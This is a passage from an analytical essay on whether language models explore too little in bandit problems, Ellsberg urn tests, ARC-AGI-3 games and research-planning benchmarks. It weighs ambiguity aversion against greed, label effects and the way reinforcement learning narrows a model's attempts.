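With a plain list of results, GPT-4 dropped the best arm about as often as the greedy rule, but it wasn't greedy. It picked the arm with the highest average less often than UCB did, perhaps because it lost track of the averages. When the prompt supplied them, GPT-4 became almost perfectly greedy and did no better. (Each GPT-4 row covers only ten runs, so the difference between 50 and 60 per cent means little.)

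Only the last of these prompts worked. In a longer test of 200 rounds, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm in 3 per cent of 40 runs with that prompt, and in 12 per cent when the prompt listed the raw results instead of the averages.

Counting choices of the least-tried arm gave inconclusive results. GPT-3.5 picked that arm between 0 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt and the source of the history. UCB's own rate ranged from 9 to 46 per cent.

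Newer systems have done better, at least on easier problems. In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the same regret as UCB1 on most three-armed problems.

### Arms that small models never try

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why Google's Gemma 2 models play greedily. On problems with ten arms and 50 rounds, the model with 2 billion parameters tried four arms on average, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried six or seven. Without written reasoning, all three tried only two or three. They tried hardly any new arms after the first ten rounds.

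Avoiding untried arms could be a sign of ambiguity aversion, since those arms are the most ambiguous. But some of the models' avoidance came from copying earlier choices. Schmied and colleagues gave the models histories of random play that ended with many repetitions of one action. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when its rewards were low. An ambiguity-averse learner would have switched to a familiar arm with higher rewards. The largest model chose the most frequent action only 14 per cent of the time, and mostly picked the arm with the best rewards so far.

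The largest model also usually failed to act on its own calculations. Schmied and colleagues told it to work out UCB's score for each arm and then play the arm with the highest score. It identified that arm correctly 87 per cent of the time, but then played it only 21 per cent of the time. In another 58 per cent of those cases, it played the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried, so the arm it passed over must have been an untried one.

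This bandit result fits ambiguity aversion best, but a model that simply continued the pattern of its earlier choices would behave the same way.

Schmied and colleagues then made the models try every arm once at the start, and the largest model nearly matched UCB. One noisy result leaves an arm almost as ambiguous as before, so a strong dislike of ambiguity should have persisted after the forced trial. This suggests that the model's difficulty was in trying an arm for the first time. But the test lasted only 50 rounds, and a learner that neglects little-tried arms can do well for that long.

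### Training models to explore

Further training, or fine-tuning, can change how much a model explores. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning and choices that led to high payoffs. The share of arms that the smallest Gemma model tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 percentage points higher than before training. Giving the model an extra point for each untried arm it chose raised the share from 50 to 70 per cent. This exploration bonus is given during training rather than added to each arm's average. Training on examples of UCB's play also worked, and brought regret close to UCB's.

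Lower regret does not always mean more exploration. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on bandit problems of 50 rounds. They trained some versions on examples of UCB's play and rewarded others for high payoffs, low regret, or matching UCB's choices. The trained models had about the same regret as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in runs six times as long as in training.

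But the trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to give up on the best arm early. Even models rewarded only for copying UCB became greedier than UCB, and they often outperformed it. A greedy learner occasionally gets stuck on a bad arm, but it usually finds a good one quickly, so its average reward over a few hundred rounds can still be higher. These rewards did not penalise ambiguity, so training can produce greedy play without ambiguity aversion.

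How greedy a choice looks also depends on the benchmark. In a sample history that Chen and colleagues print, one arm has averaged 1.015 over seven plays and another returned −0.249 in its only play. Their version of UCB, for which they chose a small exploration bonus, plays the first arm, but it would play the second with UCB1's original bonus. A model that stays with the first arm is therefore correct under their version but too greedy under UCB1.

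In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) used a rule outside the language model to control exploration. They asked the model several times to predict each arm's payoff, then added the standard deviation of its predictions to their average. This gives the system a UCB-style bonus regardless of the model's own habits, although some of the variation is only randomness in text generation. In most of their experiments, simple numerical bandit algorithms given the same text in numerical form did as well or better at a fraction of the cost.

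### Labels and negative payoffs

Unlike a bandit algorithm, a language model takes the arms' labels as input. Austin and colleagues tested how much the labels matter, using three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. In the main condition, each arm always paid the same amount, so one try was enough to learn its value. The labels were either random strings or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The words either matched the payoffs or were misleading, with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped.

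The table gives regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

| Player | Random strings | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The models explored less when given informative labels, whether or not the labels were true. On a harder task, recommending clothes to users, misleading labels that drew on general knowledge raised even Gemini's regret to 0.56. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, but the largest effects are too large to be due to chance.

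When a model avoids an arm called "Lowest", its choice reflects pessimism about the arm's reward rather than aversion to ambiguity. Pessimism could also explain avoidance under ordinary prompts, since any task description suggests something about which options are good.

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every payoff, so that the arms paid −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change which arm is best or what a trial reveals about an arm, but models that hadn't already been trying every arm tried more of them. In a separate test, the experimenters fixed the first choice and varied its payoff between −2 and 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms when the payoff was below zero. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing task.

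Austin and colleagues attribute this to a scale of expected payoffs that the models learned from their training text. A learner that expects a payoff of about zero from untried arms will leave an arm with a payoff of −25 and stay with one with a payoff of 75, whatever its attitude to ambiguity. Positive payoffs can therefore make a model look averse to unknown arms when it is only staying with an arm that exceeds its expectations for the others. A warning that the labels might mislead increased exploration only slightly, but adding an instruction to explore increased it considerably.

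### Gathering evidence with nothing at stake

In a bandit problem, gathering evidence about an arm also means accepting its payoff. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by removing payoffs from the sampling. One of four buttons showed red 90 per cent of the time, and the others showed red or green equally often. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and was then scored only on naming the biased button.

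The best strategy, always pressing the available button most likely to be the biased one, succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. People succeeded in about 61 per cent, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, did about as well.

Guiomar and colleagues then calculated how much of each player's shortfall came from pressing the wrong buttons and how much from misjudging the results. In eight models tested with both more and less reasoning, extended reasoning reduced the loss from misjudgement by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models judged the evidence at least as well as people did, but every model sampled worse than people. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of the results it had seen.

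Ambiguity aversion cannot easily explain these errors, because the models had no payoffs at stake while they sampled. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 also did the opposite of greedy play, spreading its presses over the buttons instead of returning to the most likely one. Some poor exploration in language models therefore comes from a general weakness in deciding what to look at next.

### Ellsberg's urns put to language models

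Models can nevertheless prefer known odds when there is nothing left to learn. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families. The models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 red and black balls in unspecified proportion. A red ball won the same prize from either urn. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, a preference that Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger than the usual human one.

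Risk aversion does not seem to be the reason, at least in Qwen3-4B. When the probabilities were known and reasoning was switched on, the model accepted or refused gambles almost exactly according to their expected value.

The test gives little evidence of how strong the preference is, though. The two urns offered the same prize and the model had to pick one, so even a minimal preference for known odds could produce a rate near 100 per cent. The experimenters could have measured its strength by raising the prize for the unknown urn until the model switched.

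Only red won, so the choice could also come from pessimism about red, which Ellsberg's pair of bets would have ruled out. A model may also have been trained on many discussions of Ellsberg's urns and be repeating the usual answer. Even in people, the usual pattern of choices is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it appears. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, found this pattern in an experiment where none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion can explain it.

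The models' preferences were not very stable either. One instruction-tuned OLMo model appeared neutral, but its choices largely followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns. Tak and colleagues also tried to induce sadness, which tends to make people less averse to ambiguity. Qwen3-4B chose the known urn less often when they did this by altering its internal activations, but slightly more often when they told it in the prompt to act sad.

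In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put six questions about preferences, including Ellsberg's problem, to older models 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer to five of the six, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three. Larger and newer models in their sample gave more human-like answers, and Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers somewhat less human-like, so measured preferences depend partly on the prompt.

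### Why greedy play need not be ambiguity aversion

A preference for the known urn shows that a model could be ambiguity-averse in a bandit problem, but not that this is why it explores too little. GPT-4's near-perfect greed with counts and averages in the prompt is some evidence against it. A learner that disliked ambiguity should sometimes give up a little average payoff for an arm with a longer record, and GPT-4 picked the highest average in 99 per cent of rounds. (The evidence is weak, because a greedy player's best arm is usually also the one it has tried most.)

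Greedy play could also come from assuming that the game will end soon, since exploration is worth little with few rounds left. The sample prompt in Chen and colleagues' paper does not state the number of rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did state it, and GPT-4 still explored too little with most prompts, so this assumption cannot be the whole explanation unless the model ignored the stated number.

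Shuffling the history might disrupt copying, and summarizing it removes the need to keep count. Neutral labels would deal with misleading words, and stating the number of rounds would deal with short horizons. None of these changes should make an ambiguity-averse model ambiguity-neutral.

### A test that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could test whether ambiguity aversion is responsible by comparing a model's urn preferences, the price it would pay for information and its bandit choices. The hospital example shows why all three measures are needed. The new treatment again cures either 80 or 20 per cent of patients, with equal probability. The table gives the cure rate of the old treatment above which each learner refuses to try the new one. It also gives the gain from being told the new treatment's cure rate when there are two patients and the old treatment cures 53 per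 cent.

| Learner | Limit with one patient | Limit with two patients | Gain from hearing the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, plans ahead | 50% | 56% | 0.225 |
| Ambiguity-averse, plans ahead | 45% | 52% | 0.256 |
| Pessimistic, plans ahead | 44% | 50% | 0.216 |
| Neutral, overlooks what a trial teaches | 50% | 50% | 0.270 |
| Neutral, expects only one patient | 50% | 50% | 0.135 |

The last two columns correspond to Anderson's paired measurement of an index and a price. The limit is low and the price is high for both the averse learner and a neutral learner that overlooks what a trial teaches. The one-patient column distinguishes these two, because only the averse and pessimistic learners value the new treatment less when no later patient can benefit from what they learn.

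In the urn questions, the experimenter would then ask the model what known chance of winning is as good as a bet on red from the unknown urn, and what chance is as good as a bet on black. If the two chances add up to clearly less than one, that would indicate ambiguity aversion rather than pessimism about one colour. The questions should describe unfamiliar situations so that the model cannot recognise Ellsberg's problem.

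To measure how many points a model would give up for information, the experimenter would offer to reveal an arm's true average in exchange for a deduction from the model's score. Attitudes to risk could distort this measurement. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people in a gambling task, while Claude and DeepSeek were risk-seeking. The experimenter should therefore also measure how many points the same model would give up for information about a lottery with known odds.

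In the bandit task, one arm's payoff would be known and the other's unknown. The experimenter would raise the known payoff until the model stopped trying the unknown arm, first with one round left and then with many. If the payoff at which it stops is higher with more rounds left, its choices reflect some value from learning. Repeating the task with neutral labels, with counts supplied, and with a history that someone else produced would show how much the other explanations contribute.

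None of these experiments combined these measurements in one model. Tak and colleagues tested urn choices without bandits or prices, and the bandit studies did not measure attitudes to ambiguity. Guiomar and colleagues isolated evidence gathering but did not ask how much a model would pay for evidence. The studies did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those models.

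Two separate studies of Qwen3-4B provide the closest thing to a comparison. The model strongly preferred the known urn in the test by Tak and colleagues. In *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025), where models received only verbal feedback on whether they had won a token, it reportedly chose the best arm 89 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 38 per cent for three other small models. If its dislike of the unknown urn had carried over to bandits, Qwen3-4B should have been among the worst.

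The bandit figures are doubtful, however. Lim and colleagues report that the model earned 11,150 tokens in 12,500 rounds, but the better of the two machines they describe paid out only 65 per cent of the time, so always choosing it would give about 8,100. They also report that the models tended to stay with whichever machine they tried first, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model had compared the two machines.

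## Exploration by advanced AI agents in open-ended tasks and in training

In more recent tests, stronger models have more to work out than which button to press, because they must first discover what their options do.

In modern AI, both the trained model and the training process are learners that explore. The model explores within a task when it tries something to see what happens, while its parameters stay fixed. The training process explores across many tasks by generating attempts, scoring them and adjusting the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A training process that samples widely may still produce a model that avoids every unfamiliar option, if avoiding them scored well.

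### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small video games with no stated rules. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last move. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should win. The model has to act to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

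The score for each level depends on how many actions the player used, *a*, compared with a human baseline, *h*:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that spends 10 actions finding out how the level works and another 10 finishing it scores 25 per cent. Exploration therefore lowers the score, but an agent that never explores will rarely finish a level.

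At least two of the ten people who tried each ARC-AGI-3 game solved it completely. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best score in July as 7.8 per cent. The later results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from two reviews by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

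| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent in the standard setup and 98 per cent in the adapted one. Much of its trouble in the standard setup must have come from losing track of what it had learned, rather than from reluctance to try things. GPT-4's play in bandit problems had likewise changed when the prompt supplied counts and averages.

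Zeng and colleagues obtained a similar jump with software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happens in the game. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent. But the public games are an easier test than the private ones the Foundation uses for the scores in the table. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, found that simple strategies, such as repeating one action, were enough to make some progress in all 25 public games.

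The strongest models also explore efficiently. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 52 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved.

But an ambiguity-averse player could score just as well. The games offer no safe arm, so a player who would rather avoid unfamiliar actions has no better option. The rules are also deterministic, so one try can show what a key does in a given situation, and a bad try usually wastes only a few actions. To measure attitudes to ambiguity, a designer could add a button that ends the level with a fixed score of, say, 40 per cent, then compare how often a model presses it in an unfamiliar game and in a lottery with a known chance of winning.

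### Choosing experiments

Scientific research is closer to a bandit problem, because results are noisy and each experiment uses up resources. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single processor, with a budget of 40 processor hours.

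Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model run cost $282 on average, and a human run cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, but warns that leakage may have helped it.

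Older models explored much less. OpenAI's o1 typically found one working solution and spent the rest of its budget adjusting the settings. Only 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs still improved after 30 hours, compared with 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's. Even so, none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions.

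The recent models also interpreted noise poorly. The strongest human researchers measured early on how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which is like judging a bandit arm from a single play. An ambiguity-averse researcher might be expected to repeat the experiment, but an overconfident one would skip the repeat whatever her attitude to ambiguity.

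TasteVal counts only the submission the researcher selects at the end, so a failed experiment wastes only processor time. This weakens the effect of ambiguity aversion. Suppose one method is known to score 0.50, and further tuning would raise that to 0.52. An untested method is equally likely to score 0.80 or 0.20, and the budget allows either tuning the first method or testing the second. The table gives the value of the test to three researchers.

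| Researcher | The better result counts | The test result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Square-root φ | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Maxmin | 0.50 | 0.20 |

When the better result counts, the moderately ambiguity-averse researcher values the test almost as much as the neutral one does, and both prefer it to tuning the familiar method. Only the maxmin researcher would keep tuning. She would behave much like o1, but a researcher with no other ideas would do the same.

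A researcher may run fewer experiments because they can predict the results, rather than out of reluctance. When Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments, it used processor time about 1.4 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval included no effect. In a bandit problem, by contrast, thinking for longer does not reveal an untried arm's payoff.

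### How training narrows a model's attempts

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of attempts that scored above average and lowers that of the others. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in three ways, and *r̄* is its overall success rate. In the simplest version of the method, the average push on approach *i*, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, is

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

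where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of attempts that use the approach and *r<sub>i</sub>* its success rate.

| Approach | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | +0.0086 |
| B | 9.9% | 40% | −0.0090 |
| C | 0.1% | 90% | +0.0004 |

C works best, but it gets the smallest push because the model rarely uses it. A gets a larger push, so C's share initially falls. A batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of containing C, and a run of unlucky batches can make it too rare to recover. The outcome resembles a certainty trap, but it arises because the process learns little about options it seldom samples, not because the formula penalises ambiguity.

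Yang Yue and colleagues found signs of such narrowing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt than the same models without that training, but fewer when given many attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts before the training than after it. The narrowing is not inevitable. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer on more varied problems, with measures to keep its attempts diverse, and it then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

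Researchers measure the variety of a model's attempts by their *entropy*, *H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, which is zero when the model always does the same thing. Ganqu Cui and colleagues, in the 2025 paper *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance *R* rose along a predictable curve as entropy fell:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

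Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and data. The curve implies that performance cannot exceed *b* − *a*, the level the model reaches when its outputs no longer vary. About three quarters of both the improvement and the entropy loss came in the first twelfth of training. Limiting the updates that most reduced entropy raised average scores by 2.0 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 per cent for one with 32 billion.

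An older remedy adds entropy to the reward, with a weight β. The best shares are then proportional to *e*<sup>r<sub>i</sub>/β</sup>. In the example, a weight of 0.1 gives C 98 per cent of attempts and an overall success rate of 89 per cent. A weight of 0.5 gives C 55 per cent of attempts and a success rate of 70 per cent. The entropy term therefore keeps the learner trying rare approaches, but also keeps it using bad ones. Unlike UCB's bonus, the term does not shrink as the learner finds out how good an approach is.

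Novelty bonuses shrink over time because they reward only what has been rare so far. One example is the extra point Schmied and colleagues gave for untried arms. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, also from 2025, Yuda Song and colleagues gave UCB-style bonuses for rare final answers to mathematics problems. Counting answers is practical because a problem has far fewer plausible answers than possible lines of reasoning. The bonuses improved accuracy and reduced the loss of diversity in Llama and Qwen models.

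All these methods act on attempts that the model produces. UCB1 can select an untried arm because it has a list of arms. A language model in training has no list of all the solutions it could write, so a bonus cannot direct it to an approach that it never samples.

### Exploration learned across tasks

A training process can also teach a model how to explore. The designer gives a network with memory a long series of different bandit problems and rewards it for its total payoff in each. If μ is the distribution from which the designer draws the problems, training pushes the network's policy π towards the maximum of

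$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\!\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the payoff in round *t*. A Bayesian learner with the prior μ maximises exactly the same quantity. A network that reaches the maximum therefore explores as she would, although nobody has programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

In the two-patient example, the frequencies of different problems in training become the network's prior. If the new treatment has the better cure rate in half of the training problems, training favours trying it on the first patient, as the neutral doctor does. If it is better in only 40 per cent, training favours the old treatment, as the pessimistic doctor does. The reward also has to include the second patient, because a network rewarded only for the first would learn not to experiment.

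Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues tested the prediction in 2020 in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Their trained networks behaved much like the Bayes-optimal solution on several prediction and bandit tasks, and the internal states of the two could approximately simulate each other. The networks were small and the tasks were drawn from the training distribution, so the results do not establish that a large language model explores optimally in an unfamiliar game.

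### Selection for average reward

One could argue from this result that training removes ambiguity aversion. A Bayesian who maximises her average payoff is ambiguity-neutral, so a model selected for average reward should become neutral too. For example, the averse doctor with the square-root φ never tries the new treatment, so she cures slightly fewer patients on average than the neutral doctor. Training should gradually eliminate whatever makes the model act like the averse doctor, because it lowers the model's average reward.

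In this example the pressure is weak because the averse policy's reward is only 1.3 per cent lower, but the pressure grows with the length of the problem. With hundreds of patients, a policy that tries the new treatment and keeps whichever treatment is better approaches 0.675 cures per patient, compared with 0.55 for a policy that never tries it. Losing its aversion would therefore increase a model's reward much more if it is trained on long problems.

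Some forms of ambiguity aversion do not reduce reward. If unknown urns contain half red balls on average, a model that always bets on the known urn wins as often as one that always bets on the unknown urn, so selection for average reward favors neither habit. Tak and colleagues' models could therefore have acquired a strong preference for the known urn from human writing and kept it through later training. The argument that aversion will disappear applies only to choices where it reduces reward.

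It also applies only to situations like those in training. If a new task resembles none of them, the training rewards have not determined what the model does. It may treat the task as a familiar one and act on the frequencies it has learned, or it may fall back on a habit such as refusing what it does not recognise. A model with a high average score in training could do either.

The argument also assumes that the designer rewards average performance. If the designer instead judged a policy by the kind of problem on which it does worst, training would favour the old treatment, as a maxmin doctor would. Trying the new treatment yields 1.55 cures when its cure rate is 80 per cent but only 0.68 when it is 20 per cent, while the old treatment yields 1.10 either way. Changing the mix of problems is a much smaller change that has the same effect here. Once more than 51.7 per cent of problems are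 ones where the new treatment's rate is 20 per cent, the old treatment yields more cures on average.

If the designer always gives extra weight to the same bad problems, the model only becomes pessimistic about the new treatment. To produce ambiguity aversion, the extra weight must depend on the model's choices, so that bad treatments are more common when the model bets on success and good ones are more common when it bets on failure. In *Beyond Bayes-Optimality* (2022), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues showed that changing how the training process generates the learner's experience can produce agents that are sensitive to ambiguity, as well as agents that are sensitive to risk.

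### Rare failures and irreversible trials

Heavy penalties for rare failures can make a model cautious even if training rewards the average. Suppose an unfamiliar action gains 1 point in 999 of 1,000 tasks and loses 2,000 points in the remaining one. It loses about 1 point on average, so a neutral learner should avoid it. But if a training run tries the action in only 100 tasks, there is a 90 per cent chance that the failure never occurs, in which case training will encourage the action. If the failure does occur, the penalty may suppress the action so strongly that the model stops trying it. The model would then keep avoiding the action even if a later change made it safe.

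The model could learn from the penalty that this particular action is dangerous, that it should check before acting, or that unfamiliar actions in general are bad. Only the last lesson would look like ambiguity aversion across many tasks, and a test that contained only the original action could not distinguish it from the other two.

After deployment, some trials cannot be undone. Suppose an agent has to process data worth 1,000 points and could first run an untested command. The agent assigns a 95 per cent probability to the command working, which would raise the value to 1,100, and 5 per cent to it destroying everything. The command yields 1,045 points on average, so an ambiguity-neutral agent runs it. An ambiguity-averse agent with the square-root φ values the command at 993 points, so it processes the data without running it.

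If the neutral and averse agents can try the command on a copy for 5 points, both do so. The neutral agent expects 1,090 points from this plan, and the averse agent values it at almost exactly that. They disagree only when they must risk the data to find out what the command does.
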